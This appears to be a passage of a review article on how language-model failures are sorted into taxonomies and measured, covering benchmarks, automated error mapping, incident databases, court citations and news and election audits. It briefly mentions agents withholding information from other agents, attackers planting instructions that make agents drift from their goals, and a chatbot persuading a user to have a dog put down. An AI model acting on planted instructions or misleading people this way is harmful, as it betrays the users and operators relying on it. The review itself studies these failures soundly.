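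Evidence from the new lens is still tentative. *J-Lens: A Failed Replication on GPT-2* warns that a lens can score well just by predicting common tokens such as commas. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* predicts that the technique will be useful mainly for suggesting hypotheses, with many false positives.

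## Sorting failures into categories, by people and by models

Tracing an error through a model's internal computation takes a lot of work, and researchers have done it for only a few errors. To find out which kinds of error are common, they sort large numbers of wrong answers by what the errors look like. People first did this by hand, and models now do much of it.

### Reading failures and naming patterns

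In open coding, someone reads failures without a fixed list of categories and names patterns as they appear. They merge categories that describe the same thing, split those that mix different things, and continue until few failures remain uncategorized. They then write definitions so that other people, or models, can label more failures.

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied systems in which several model-driven agents divide up a task. They built a taxonomy of failures, called MAST, from 150 traces, which are records of what the agents wrote and did. They then used a model to label more failures, and their dataset has more than 1,600 labeled traces from seven popular frameworks for building such systems.

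MAST lists 14 failure modes in three groups. The first group covers problems with the specification, such as an agent ignoring a task requirement. The second covers breakdowns between agents, such as one agent withholding information that another needs. The third covers failures to check the work or to stop at the right time.

These modes can share causes, and each can have more than one. *LumiMAS* (2025), which presents a tool for monitoring such systems, matches several known causes of failure to MAST's modes. Hallucination could lead to three of them: agents restarting a conversation and losing the context, drifting from the goal, or acting inconsistently with their own reasoning. An attacker who plants instructions in the agents' input could also make them drift from the goal.

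Because a failure can also have several interacting causes, *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows more than one label per failure. This is more realistic, but the percentages can then add up to more than 100, so they no longer show how the failures divide among the categories.

### How the first error hides the next one

In *Can LLM Coding Assistants Support Emerging Programming Languages?*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) used open coding to categorize failed programs. They built CangjieBench, a set of 248 tasks in Cangjie, a programming language released in 2024 that rarely appears in training data. One author read 788 failed programs written by GPT-5 and merged or split categories until no large group remained unlabeled. This produced six categories, and the researchers added a seventh for programs that ran out of time.

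They chose GPT-5 because weaker models' failures came almost entirely from writing code in the style of other languages, which would have left little to categorize. Two other models then labeled nearly 11,000 failures by six models and agreed on about 99% of them. This labeling was relatively easy because the labelers could see the error message from the compiler (the program that checks code and translates it into a form a computer can run) or from the failed run.

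The table shows how the failures changed when the researchers added a short guide to Cangjie's grammar to the prompt. The models wrote 1,488 programs in each condition. The counts are calculated from the published percentages.

| First failure | No guide | With grammar guide |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax from another language | 83.9% (about 1,186) | 30.0% (about 283) |
| Misused or nonexistent library function | 12.4% (about 175) | 34.6% (about 327) |
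| Wrong data type or changing a fixed value | 2.6% (about 37) | 16.3% (about 154) |
| Logic error | 0.6% (about 8) | 9.2% (about 87) |
| All failures, including other types | 1,414 | 944 |

Logic errors increased about tenfold, almost certainly because fixing the syntax exposed existing mistakes, not because the guide made the models worse at logic. Each program gets a label only for its first failure, and a program that does not compile never reaches the tests that would reveal a logic error. A category's share of failures can therefore rise because developers have fixed errors in another category.

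Cheng and colleagues also tested whether familiar programming languages interfere with unfamiliar ones by giving models a correct Python solution to translate into Cangjie. With the grammar guide, GPT-5's success rate on the function-writing tasks fell from 64.0% to 44.5% when it was also given the Python solution, mostly because fewer programs compiled. This result is better evidence about the cause of the syntax errors than the label alone.

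### ErrorMap: from wrong answers to categories

Open coding becomes impractical with thousands of failures from dozens of benchmarks. Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026) automated the whole process in *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*. ErrorMap is their method for building a taxonomy from any set of wrong answers, and ErrorAtlas is the general taxonomy they built with it.

One question in their data asks what Tasmar, a drug for Parkinson's disease, contains. The reference answer lists the active ingredient, tolcapone, and 13 inactive ingredients. GPT-4o named tolcapone and explained what it does, but left out the inactive ingredients.

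ErrorMap first gives an analyst model the question, the wrong answer, the reference answer and, if available, up to three correct answers from other models. The analyst lists what a correct answer requires and checks the wrong answer against each requirement, quoting evidence. It then describes the first major error and gives it a short label. For the Tasmar question, the label was "Omission of Required Ingredient List".

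The next stage uses only these labels. A model reads them in batches of up to 500, along with how often each occurs, and drafts no more than 25 categories. It revises the list as it reads more batches, then checks it for overlaps. In a separate step, a model assigns each label to one category. The Tasmar error belongs under "Missing Required Element". The process can then repeat within each category to produce subcategories.

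Choosing the first major error makes sense because later mistakes often follow from it, but it can hide other errors, as with the Cangjie programs. The analyst must also find the right error, and a plausible explanation can be wrong. *LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge* (Chirkova, Ajayi and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which software marked an answer wrong because it did not contain the reference answer word for word. The reference gave a name in Russian, and the model had written it in English. GPT-4o wrongly blamed extra information in the answer, which would not have prevented a match.

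In the Tasmar example, the reference answer may be too strict. Someone who asks what a drug contains may want only the active ingredient, which GPT-4o supplied. The analyst is allowed to report no error, but its instructions describe the response as one that "was labeled incorrect", which encourages it to look for one.

### What ErrorAtlas contains

To build ErrorAtlas, Ashury-Tahan and colleagues collected answers from 83 models on 35 datasets covering general knowledge, mathematics, medicine, tables, code and the use of software tools. They sampled about 10% of each model's failures on each dataset, 7,049 in total, and used gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model, to analyze them.

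The result was 17 categories. The table shows the ten most common and compares them with errors on three difficult benchmarks: MMLU-Pro, GPQA and Omni-MATH.

| Category | All datasets (%) | Three hard benchmarks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Missing required element | 15.6 | 8 |
| Misinterpreted specification | 11.5 | 6 |
| Logical reasoning error | 9.1 | 35 |
| Incorrect identification | 9.0 | 12 |
| Computation error | 8.5 | 22 |
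| Output formatting error | 7.7 | Under 1 |
| Irrelevant content | 7.1 | Under 1 |
| Factual error | 5.7 | 3 |
| Incomplete reasoning | 5.0 | 3 |
| Counting or enumeration error | 4.7 | 5 |
| Other categories and unsorted errors | 16.3 | 6 |

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues argue that researchers have neglected the error category of missing elements, which affected 82 of 83 models. In one example, a model had to find all positive whole numbers a, b and c that satisfy a³ + b³ + c³ = 2001. It found all three orderings of 10, 10 and 1 but gave only one as its final answer.

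The overall percentages are hard to interpret. If 9.1% of the 7,049 errors were logical, there would be about 640 of them, but the three hard benchmarks alone account for 947. The percentages may weight each dataset equally, regardless of how many errors it contributed. The paper's main list of categories, described as sorted by prevalence, puts logical reasoning first and missing elements second. The most common error therefore seems to depend on how the researchers weight the datasets.

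ErrorAtlas has no category for false presuppositions, popularity bias or paradoxes. If a model says when two cars will meet although they are driving apart, the error might be classed as a misinterpreted specification or a logical reasoning error. The counting category mostly covers errors in combinatorial problems, such as counting a case twice, rather than errors in counting letters or the items in a list. The missing categories may still be real, because most of the benchmarks contain few questions that would bring out such errors, and the method groups errors by the skill that failed, which would make a bias towards a famous answer hard to see.

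### How many errors are reasoning errors

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues classify about 44% of errors on the three hard benchmarks as only weakly related to reasoning, although those benchmarks are supposed to be difficult because of the reasoning they require. A developer who looked only at the scores might therefore try to improve a model's reasoning when many of its errors had other causes.

This figure can be reconstructed from the published counts. Of 2,744 errors, 1,528 were logical reasoning errors, incorrect identifications, misinterpreted specifications or incomplete reasoning. The other 1,216 were 44.3% of the total, and just over half of them (613) were computation errors.

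Only some computation errors involve reasoning. Multiplying 17 by 24 incorrectly is a technical slip, but ErrorAtlas also includes "faulty derivations" in the category. One of its examples is a model that counted the regions created by nine planes using a formula whose conditions the planes did not meet. Most people would call that a reasoning mistake. If all computation errors counted as reasoning errors, the share of non-reasoning errors would fall from 44% to 22%.

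The instructions to the analyst may bias the labels in the opposite direction. They direct it to focus on the model's thinking rather than on technical execution, and to name the underlying error instead of using labels such as "Wrong multiple choice selection". Some purely technical mistakes may therefore have received labels that sound like reasoning errors. The evidence supports the claim that low scores on these benchmarks have several causes, but not a precise estimate of each cause's share.

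A comparison with human labels also shows that the results depend on the choice of categories. The MMLU-Pro paper sorts GPT-4o's errors by hand and attributes 35% to a lack of specific knowledge. In ErrorAtlas, factual errors make up only 3% of the total for the three hard benchmarks. That total includes two other benchmarks and more models, which probably explains some of the difference, but some knowledge errors may also be among the 12% that ErrorAtlas calls incorrect identification. When Ashury-Tahan and colleagues used ErrorMap to build a separate five-category taxonomy for MMLU-Pro, the resulting distribution of GPT-4o's errors was close to the human one.

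### How well the checks support ErrorMap

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues report that their assignment of errors to categories is 92% accurate. To measure this, they showed a second model an error with its assigned category and a randomly chosen one, and asked which category fitted better.

This test is easy because a random alternative is rarely similar to the correct category. For an error in logic, the alternative might be "Unit Conversion Error", which nobody would choose. It is harder to choose between similar categories, such as "Logical Reasoning Error" and "Incomplete Reasoning". Suppose the second model could not distinguish each category from two others. With 16 possible alternatives, the test would offer one of those two only one time in eight, and the model would then guess correctly half the time, so it would still score about 94%. A better test would offer all 17 categories, or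 at least the most similar alternative.

The second model also accepted 91% of the analyst's explanations, but checking a given explanation is easier than finding the error independently.

The researchers reworded the analyst's instructions and compared 100 of the resulting labels with the originals by hand. The two labels expressed the same idea in 45% of cases, differed in how specific they were in 30%, and named different errors in 25%. The researchers suggest that some of these errors may have had more than one reasonable description. Even so, the choice of "first major error" evidently depends partly on the wording of the prompt.

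Broad categories can stay the same even when individual labels change, because two different labels may fall into the same category. To test this, Ashury-Tahan and colleagues rebuilt the taxonomy twice. With a reworded prompt and a larger sample, 88% of the original categories had a match. With a different model and half the original sample, only 52% did, although these included eight of the ten most common. Factual errors and counting errors had no match in this second version.

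The researchers judged the matches by hand, and some were loose. For example, they paired "Counting/Enumeration Error" with "Statistical or Probability Miscalculation", and "Unit Conversion Error" with "Incorrect Data Handling". The large categories look fairly stable, but there is little reason to treat the smaller ones as fixed properties of language models. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) describes ErrorAtlas's categories as labels that researchers chose, which only approximate underlying failure modes that nobody can observe directly. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026) argues that researchers should establish how reliable a category is before comparing its rate across models.

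### How many categories to make

The number of categories also depends on the instructions. ErrorMap allows up to 25 at each level. In *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), a model merged descriptions of errors in stages, with instructions to finish with 12 to 18 types. People then looked for duplicates, overlaps and types that were too narrow. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) merged more than 60 categories from 27 papers, including MAST's 14 modes, into six.

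The order in which a model reads the errors can also affect the categories. Chirkova and colleagues' method goes through failures one at a time and asks a model whether each fits an existing type or needs a new one. The first failure always creates a type, which then influences how the model classifies the next. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) applies a similar rule to batches. The model must keep every existing category and add one only when nothing fits, and near-duplicates are merged afterward. This produced 8 categories with 56 subcategories, but the paper warns that another run could produce different labels and counts.

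A model may also list errors described in its training data instead of those in the traces. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026) presents a method that lets a model suggest likely failures in advance but keeps only those supported by evidence in the traces.

### Grouping errors by similarity

Software can also group failures by using embeddings. These are the lists of numbers that models use for tokens, but they can also represent whole texts. Texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings, so software can treat each text as a point, measure the distances between points, and group those that are close together.

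Clustering programs then group nearby points. With k-means, the user chooses the number of groups, and the program assigns every point to one of them. HDBSCAN forms groups from dense regions and leaves out isolated points as noise, so the number of groups depends on the data and on settings such as the minimum group size.

*SEAL* (Rajani, Liang and colleagues, 2022) used k-means to group the worst errors of programs that classify reviews as positive or negative. It then used GPT-3 to name each group, so people didn't have to read every review to find what a group had in common. One program classified 95% of Yelp reviews correctly, but only 83% of reviews of frozen custard and 72% of reviews of waterfront businesses.

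The last group contained 11 reviews, and the program got eight of them right. More importantly, "frozen custard reviews" describes a topic, not what went wrong. People using the tool could sometimes find a more informative pattern. In a case study, they noticed that one program did poorly on reviews by customers who had expected a bad experience but had a good one. That description is much more useful because it suggests why the program made mistakes and would also apply to other reviews, such as those of hotels.

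Embedding descriptions of the errors can reduce the influence of topic. *GRACE* (2026) did this with about 30,000 faulty reasoning steps. HDBSCAN sorted them into 138 groups and left 14% as noise. But six of the 20 largest groups described the same type of mistake, confusing one thing or attribute with another, in different subject areas. Errors of logic all fell into one group of 10,700, which needed a second round of sorting. To turn the clusters into a taxonomy, somebody still had to decide which differences mattered.

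Chirkova and colleagues compared how people and automatic methods grouped 297 failures from 12 datasets. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement with the human grouping and 1 means an identical grouping, clustering with embeddings scored 0.05 or less, and GPT-4o reading the failures one at a time scored 0.14. Both scores are low, but people might also disagree with one another about how to group the same failures.

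### Testing a category on new cases

*Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models* (Tong, Jones and Steinhardt, 2023) added a way to test the categories. The paper's tool, MultiMon, looks for errors in CLIP, a model that many image generators use to turn a written description into numbers. If CLIP produces nearly the same numbers for "a table with a few cups" and "a table with many cups", an image generator that relies on it cannot easily tell the two apart. At least one of the images generated from these descriptions will probably be wrong, so MultiMon can find likely errors without a set of correct answers.

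MultiMon gives GPT-4 150 such pairs and prompts it to describe general patterns. Across two collections of sentences, GPT-4 described 14 patterns, including a failure to distinguish sentences with negation from those without it. GPT-4 then wrote 82 new pairs for each description. For 12 of the 14 patterns, CLIP confused the sentences in at least half of the new pairs.

Without the examples, GPT-4 named only two of the 14 patterns. It also wrote the new pairs knowing which weakness they should expose, so the success rates may not apply to every sentence that fits a description. In a separate check, people judged that image generators got 80.0% of MultiMon's pairs wrong, compared with 20.5% for a baseline.

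### Searching for new failures

All these methods, except for the last step of MultiMon, sort failures that have already been collected. PROBELLM, the software by Huang and colleagues, creates new questions as it runs and uses the results to choose where to search next.

It starts with questions from an existing benchmark. A second model then writes new questions, using web search and Python to work out and check the answers. In the main experiments, that model was GPT-5.2.

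The software can search in two ways. Broad search picks representative questions from the topics covered so far and prompts for a question on a different topic, so it might move from database design to chemistry. Local search stays on the same topic and makes small changes to an existing question, such as replacing a name or an attribute. It would try several more database problems to see whether an error recurs.

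The questions form a tree. Each new question is a branch of the one that prompted it, and the software records how often it has extended each branch and how many of those attempts exposed an error. To choose between the branches v of a question u, it calculates

score(v) = E(v)/N(v) + β √(ln N(u) / N(v))

Here N(v) is the number of times the software has tried branch v, E(v) is the number of those tries that produced a failure, and N(u) is the number of visits to the parent question. The first term is the failure rate so far. The second is a bonus for branches with few tries, weighted by β.

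Suppose β is 0.5 and the parent has had 12 visits. One branch has produced 6 failures in 10 tries, and another has produced 1 in 2.

| Branch | Failure rate | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 failures in 10 tries | 0.60 | 0.5 × √(2.485/10) ≈ 0.25 | 0.85 |
| 1 failure in 2 tries | 0.50 | 0.5 × √(2.485/2) ≈ 0.56 | 1.06 |

The software picks the second branch despite its lower failure rate, because two tries give only a rough estimate of how often it fails. If the next question there produces no failure, the branch will have 1 failure in 3 tries. Its score will then drop to about 0.80, below the first branch's 0.85, and the search will return to the first branch. The software uses the same type of rule to choose between broad and local search.

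### From new failures to failure modes

After the search, PROBELLM computes an embedding of each failed question together with a model's description of the error, so the question's topic still has some influence on how the failures are grouped.

HDBSCAN groups the failures, and a model writes a description of each group. For larger groups, it receives a few typical failures and some from the edge of the group. Each failure from the edge comes with the most similar question that the tested model answered correctly. Suppose a group contains failures to count letters in long words. Without the correctly answered questions, the description might be "cannot count letters". If those questions involve short words, a better description would mention word length.

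In one group, the tested model had to design a library database that stores each fact only once. It created a table for authors but also kept an author column in the table of books. Changing an author's name would then mean updating both tables. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model was following common templates without checking them against the rules, although the answers alone cannot confirm this.

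People checked a sample of the results and judged about 94% of the reference answers correct. When they saw four failures from one group and one from another, they picked out the odd one 93% of the time. On average, they rated the descriptions 4.3 to 4.5 out of 5 for accuracy, detail and usefulness. These ratings only show that the descriptions fit the failures people saw. Writing new questions from each description, as MultiMon does, would show whether the descriptions also predict new failures.

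For the five models with published figures, HDBSCAN left between 32% and 51% of failures ungrouped, as noise. The groups also depended on its settings. Two failures that shared a group under at least one setting did so under 55% to 82% of the settings on average, depending on the model. Huang and colleagues call this stable, which seems fair for the upper end but optimistic for the lower end.

They also found that models with higher error rates had more groups of failures (a correlation of 0.864), and took this as a sign that weaker models fail in more varied ways. They may be right, but every model received the same number of questions, so HDBSCAN had more failures to group for the weaker models. That could produce more groups even if the errors were no more varied.

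### Why a search does not give the rate users meet

PROBELLM often produced very high error rates. When its search started from a benchmark of basic Python problems, Llama 3.1 8B got 90% of the questions wrong. Two other automated methods that started from the same benchmark produced error rates of 46% and 38% for the same model.

The differences arise because these methods are designed to find failures. Suppose that 2% of users' questions involve unit conversion, and that a model gets 60% of those and 5% of all others wrong. Users would see an error rate of 0.02 × 60% + 0.98 × 5%, or about 6%. If a search found this weakness and 80% of its questions involved unit conversion, the measured error rate would be 0.80 × 60% + 0.20 × 5%, or 49%. Both rates are correct, but for different sets of questions.

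Local search can also produce 20 versions of one question that all expose the same mistake. They count as 20 failures, even if no user would ever ask anything similar.

Error rates also depend on which model writes the questions. GPT-5.2 got 32% of questions wrong when Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote them and 46% when Llama 3.3 70B did. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figures were 31% and 56%. Gemini did slightly better than GPT-5.2 on Claude's questions and clearly worse on Llama's, so these rates are not a reliable way to rank models either.

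Faulty reference answers distort results more for stronger models. In a comparison of successive OpenAI models, GPT-5.2 was marked wrong on 29% of PROBELLM's questions. If about 6% of all the reference answers were incorrect and GPT-5.2 had answered those questions correctly, roughly a fifth of its apparent failures would be due to faulty reference answers.

The failures can still help repair a model. Huang and colleagues trained two models on a mixture of questions the models had previously got right and wrong. Both improved on questions that had exposed errors, with the largest gains at around 150 to 200 training examples, and their scores on ordinary benchmarks stayed about the same. To decide which failures to repair first, a developer also needs to know how often users ask each kind of question, which only records of actual use can show.

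## Errors observed in systems in use

Evidence about errors in everyday use comes from news reports, court decisions, users' conversations with chatbots, and tests that imitate users' questions. Outside the tests, an error becomes known only if someone notices it and has a reason to report it.

### Incident databases

The AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository collect publicly reported cases in which AI caused harm. Typically, someone affected by an error notices it, a journalist writes about it, and a reader submits the article to a database, whose editors review it.

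Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, combined the two databases and kept the 499 incidents in which generative AI (software that produces text, images, audio or video) was at fault. Two researchers practiced coding on a random tenth of the incidents, then coded the rest separately and settled disagreements by discussion. For each incident, they recorded whom it affected, up to two kinds of harm, and every failure mode that contributed.

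The paper defines failure modes more broadly than Huang and colleagues do, to include what people do with a system. For example, a deepfake used for fraud counts as a failure even though the software did what its user wanted. The table shows the ten most relevant of the paper's 14 failure modes.

| Failure mode | Incidents | Share of 499 |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 198 | 39.7% |
| Problems with how developers collect and use data | 86 | 17.2% |
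| Undisclosed or unwelcome use | 80 | 16.0% |
| Hallucination | 56 | 11.2% |
| Breaking the norms of a situation, such as by producing gibberish | 36 | 7.2% |
| Poor training data | 25 | 5.0% |
| Professional use without proper checking | 23 | 4.6% |
| Weakness against adversarial prompts | 19 | 3.8% |
| Failure of safety guardrails | 13 | 2.6% |
| Failure of commonsense reasoning | 2 | 0.4% |

Hallucination's share is low partly because only 219 of the incidents involved systems that produce text. Many of the others were deepfakes. But even if all 56 hallucinations came from text systems, they would make up only about 26% of the text incidents.

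Hallucination was the failure mode most often associated with harm to users. Most incidents, however, harmed people who were not using the system, such as the subjects of fake pornography or the victims of impersonation. An earlier analysis of 639 incidents involving all kinds of AI found the opposite. Li and colleagues think the results differ because generative AI causes harm in different ways. The method may also have contributed, because language models classified the incidents in the earlier study and people did so in this one.

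When a report did not say whether anyone was harmed, the researchers assumed the worst case. For example, one report concerned a chatbot that convinced a user to have a dog put down. Nobody knew whether the advice was wrong, but the researchers coded the incident as if it were.

In *How Does AI Fail Us?*, Zhan, Sun and Miranda (2023) sorted 466 incidents from 2013 to 2023, a period that mostly predates ChatGPT, into six types: artifact malfunction, artifact misuse, algorithmic bias, agency oversight, situational unresponsiveness and value misalignment. They used a computer-assisted method that, like open coding, builds categories from the cases. An invented court case and a miscounted list would presumably both be artifact malfunctions, so this typology is too coarse to separate the errors that controlled tests distinguish.

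### Why incident counts are not error rates

Sensational errors are more likely to reach a database. Li and colleagues warn that deepfake impersonations may be overreported because the public understands them easily. Companies have little incentive to publish problems they find in their own testing. People who use AI at work without permission may hide both the use and any mistakes it causes. Both databases also define an incident as a single event, which excludes harm that builds up gradually.

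Omissions are especially easy to miss. A reader can look up an invented court case and find that it doesn't exist, but a reader who doesn't know what an answer should have contained has no reason to look for the missing part. Suppose 1,000 people receive an answer that leaves out something important, and 100 receive an answer with an invented source. If 1% of the first group and 50% of the second notice the problem, they will find 10 omissions and 50 inventions, so inventions will look five times as common as omissions when they are a tenth as common. This may be why omissions have no category of their own among the 14 failure modes, while ErrorAtlas, which compares answers with a list of requirements, ranks missing elements at or near the top.

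As with hand-made archives, even a complete list of errors would not give an error rate. Suppose one chatbot appears in 40 incident reports and its rival in 10. If the first handled a billion conversations and the rival 50 million, the first had one report for every 25 million conversations and the rival one for every 5 million, so the rival would be five times as likely per conversation to cause a reported incident. For the same reason, a growing number of incidents may only mean that more people are using AI.

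The databases are still good evidence that certain errors cause harm outside the laboratory. They can also show how an error combines with a person's actions, which a benchmark cannot.

### Invented citations in court

Court filings are the clearest example of such a combination. Li and colleagues linked some hallucination incidents to harm to human rights and civil liberties, and all but one of these involved false information presented in court. They coded the court incidents as both hallucination and improper use, because a model had invented the information and a person had failed to check it. In a Canadian divorce case, a lawyer who had cited invented cases said she had not realized ChatGPT could make things up.

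Courts are unusually likely to catch citations to cases that don't exist. Opposing lawyers have a reason to look up every case a filing cites, and they can easily show if one is made up. A judge may then describe the problem in a public decision. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin collects such decisions in a public database.

A database of this kind leaves out invented citations that nobody checked or that a lawyer removed before filing. It also doesn't count the error-free filings that lawyers prepared with AI. If the number of decisions rises, models may be inventing more cases, more lawyers may be using AI, or judges may be checking more carefully, so the count could go up while models become more accurate.

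The database is also a poor guide to other legal errors. A model may cite a real case but omit a more important one. That mistake could lose the lawsuit, and the opposing side has no reason to point it out if the missing case would have hurt its position.

### Audits of news answers

Audits avoid some of these problems because the researchers choose the questions and check every answer. This lets them calculate an error rate, but only for the questions they chose.

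In 2025 the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC studied how AI assistants answer questions about the news. According to the *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), journalists from 22 organizations in 18 countries evaluated more than 3,000 responses in 14 languages. Each organization asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 questions, and some added questions about local issues. DW (2025) reports that the journalists did not know which assistant had written each answer.

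According to EBU (2025), 45% of the answers had at least one significant issue, meaning one that could materially mislead a user. Serious sourcing problems affected 31% of answers, and major accuracy problems affected 20%. According to ASIS, an association of security professionals, 81% of the answers had at least one problem when minor ones are included.

A correct statement with a misleading source could count as a significant issue, so the 45% is not the share of answers that were false. Gemini also raised the average considerably, with significant issues in 76% of its answers, mostly because of its sources. If each assistant supplied a quarter of the answers, the other three averaged about 35%.

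There were signs of improvement. ASIS compares the results with a BBC study published in February 2025. The share of answers to the BBC's questions that had significant issues fell from 51% in that study to 37% in the later one.

Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a separate audit by Forum AI, which asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained a factual error, and 90% failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. The questions, the grading and two of the four assistants were different from those in 2025, so these results do not show that assistants have become worse since then.

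### What the journalists found

The *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* sorts the journalists' examples into 38 failure modes. Fourteen concern sources and eight concern accuracy. The others include altered quotes, missing viewpoints, opinion presented as fact, and overconfidence. Public broadcasters designed the list around their own editorial standards, which is why it has so many categories for sources and only one for failures of reasoning or logic.

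In one example of a reasoning failure, Perplexity wrote that a Georgian broadcaster's website had no information about whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, but concluded that, according to the broadcaster, he had not. In another answer, ChatGPT applied a correct count to the wrong area. It stated that there had been only seven cases of bird flu in the UK and Europe, when seven was the number for the UK alone.

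When asked whether Türkiye was in the EU, ChatGPT linked to a Wikipedia article on "European Union Enlargement Goals for 2040". Neither the article nor an official policy of that name exists. The question did not mention such a policy, so the model invented it without a false premise from the user.

When asked in May 2025 who the pope was, ChatGPT named Francis, who had died, even though the source it cited correctly named Leo XIV. The toolkit classifies this as out-of-date information. But popularity bias could also explain it, because Francis had been pope for 12 years and far more text named him than his successor. Researchers could separate the two explanations by asking about officeholders who were replaced at the same time, some of whom had been written about much more than others.

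An answer can have several failure modes in the toolkit, and some of them describe different stages of the same problem. For example, Copilot reported that NATO had 30 members and that Sweden had not yet joined. It had accurately summarized a 2023 news article, but the article was out of date by the time of the test, when Sweden had joined and NATO had 32 members.

### Audits of voting information

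Voting questions are well suited to audits because officials publish the correct answers. A wrong answer can also do obvious harm if it leads someone to miss a deadline.

Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* describes tests from 2024 in which a majority of the testers rated about half the answers to election questions inaccurate. One answer from Llama 2 was that Californians could vote by text message. PBS reported that four of five chatbots gave answers wrongly stating that voters in Nevada could not register in the last weeks before an election, though the state has allowed registration on election day since 2019. The shared mistake suggests a common cause, such as older web pages or the influence of rules in other states.

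*New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) describes a much larger test, conducted before the November 2026 US midterm elections. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a firm to collect 151,872 answers from seven AI services. The questions were Google autocomplete suggestions, used verbatim, so they were probably closer to what voters ask than questions written by researchers.

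In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics contained outdated or inaccurate information, and 5.9% could have misled a voter about a date or a required step. Across all types of question, including those about candidates, 5.1% of answers contained a clear factual error.

About one in three of Claude's answers to voting questions was wrong or outdated, compared with one in four of Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's. The other four services averaged about 7%, assuming all seven supplied equal numbers of answers. A voter's choice of service could therefore matter more than the overall average suggests. Claude had the highest error rate of these three even though it led on the nonsense questions in BullshitBench. Giving the right registration deadline may depend more on finding a current web page than rejecting a meaningless question does.

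Some audits put more weight on incomplete answers. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reported on a study that found nearly a third of voting answers incomplete or outdated. *AI and Elections* (States United Democracy Center, 2026) also examined completeness and found that, in its tests, ChatGPT and Google's AI directed voters to their state's official election website less than half the time. Users can easily overlook such omissions.

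Models can also fail to answer questions. Gardner reports that 32% of voting questions asked in Spanish produced a refusal, an error message or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. A test that counted only false statements would not detect this difference.

*Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), published by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, audited answers to election questions for ten states. The Institute chose states partly because their rules had recently changed or might soon change. This is a sensible way to find outdated answers, but a national sample would probably contain fewer of them.

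### Voter guides and the cost of saying nothing

The *Washington Post* asked six chatbots to write voter guides for addresses in every US county. In *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, Schaul and Duncan (2026) analyzed more than 3,000 of the results. Every address was in a congressional district with a House race, so they could count missing answers as well as wrong ones.

The chatbots did not name a district in 48% of the guides. When they did name one, it was wrong 22% of the time. Combining these figures gives the results for all the guides:

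| Congressional district in the guide | Share of all guides |
|---|---|
| Correct | About 41% |
| Wrong | About 11% |
| Missing | 48% |

Claude and Alexa+ gave a wrong district for more than one address in five. ChatGPT, Google AI Mode and Perplexity were wrong least often, but only because they usually did not name a district. Whether they did better depends on how much harm a wrong district does compared with a missing one. A voter who reads about the wrong candidates may not realize it until election day, but could notice sooner if the guide named no district.

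Some chatbots also invented Senate races. ChatGPT listed one in Missouri, and Alexa listed the New York seat held by Chuck Schumer, although neither state had a Senate election that year. The prompt asked which races were on the ballot and did not say there was a Senate race. The chatbots may have listed the races on a typical ballot, much as models complete familiar riddles, but the answers alone cannot confirm this.

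Other errors came from the web. ChatGPT gave the wrong district for an address in Burke County, Georgia, because it relied on a small website, much of whose content was AI-generated. The site's owner fixed the mistake after the journalists contacted him. A voter sees the same wrong answer whether a language model accurately summarizes a false page or invents a district, but these are different kinds of error, and correcting the page fixes only the first.

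Amazon told the *Post* that it had found the cause of Alexa's errors and paused its voter guides. OpenAI and Anthropic pointed to partnerships with Democracy Works, which supplies official voting information, and OpenAI added that it fixes problems when it learns of them. Google said that its systems check claims against trusted data, and Microsoft said that it was looking into the results. Perplexity declined to comment, and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, did not respond.

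Schaul and Duncan found that OpenAI and Amazon appeared to change how their chatbots handled these requests after the newspaper contacted them. The published error rates may therefore no longer apply.

### What users and engineers notice

Unlike incident reports, chat logs include conversations in which nothing went wrong, so researchers can calculate a complaint rate by counting replies such as "that's wrong" and dividing by the number of conversations. This rate can be higher or lower than the error rate, because users sometimes object to correct answers and overlook some errors.

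Users recognize some categories of error much more easily than others. Someone who asks for ten suggestions and receives nine can count them. Someone who asks where an invented festival took place probably believes it exists, and someone who shares a common misconception will be satisfied when a model repeats it. Complaints in chat logs would therefore probably overstate how common counting errors are relative to the other categories. Expert review of a random sample of the same conversations would correct for this but take much more work.

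Engineers see other problems because they also have access to the software around the model. Vinay (2025), in *Failure Modes in LLM Systems*, lists 15 failure modes of applications built on language models. They fall into three groups of five:

| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Reasoning | Hallucination, contradicting an earlier statement, repeating a step endlessly |
| Input and context | Ambiguous prompts, hidden instructions from an attacker, lost conversation history |
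| System and operation | Calling a tool that doesn't exist, breaking a business rule, loss of accuracy from cutting costs |

Many errors in systems in use could not be identified from a collection of wrong answers alone. If a long conversation exceeds the amount of text a model can process, the software may drop the earliest messages, including any instructions in them. The model then can't follow those instructions, which looks to the user like a reasoning error. An operator might also save money by switching some requests to a weaker model, so the same product could make more errors on some days than on others. Vinay argues that users notice this kind of decline long before monitoring systems do.

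The taxonomy is a useful checklist, but it gives no rates for the 15 failure modes. It also relies heavily on earlier research. Several of its descriptions use names from MAST, including "step repetition" and "conversation reset", so the overlap between the two lists is not independent evidence that these failures are common in commercial products.

### Which of the four categories appear

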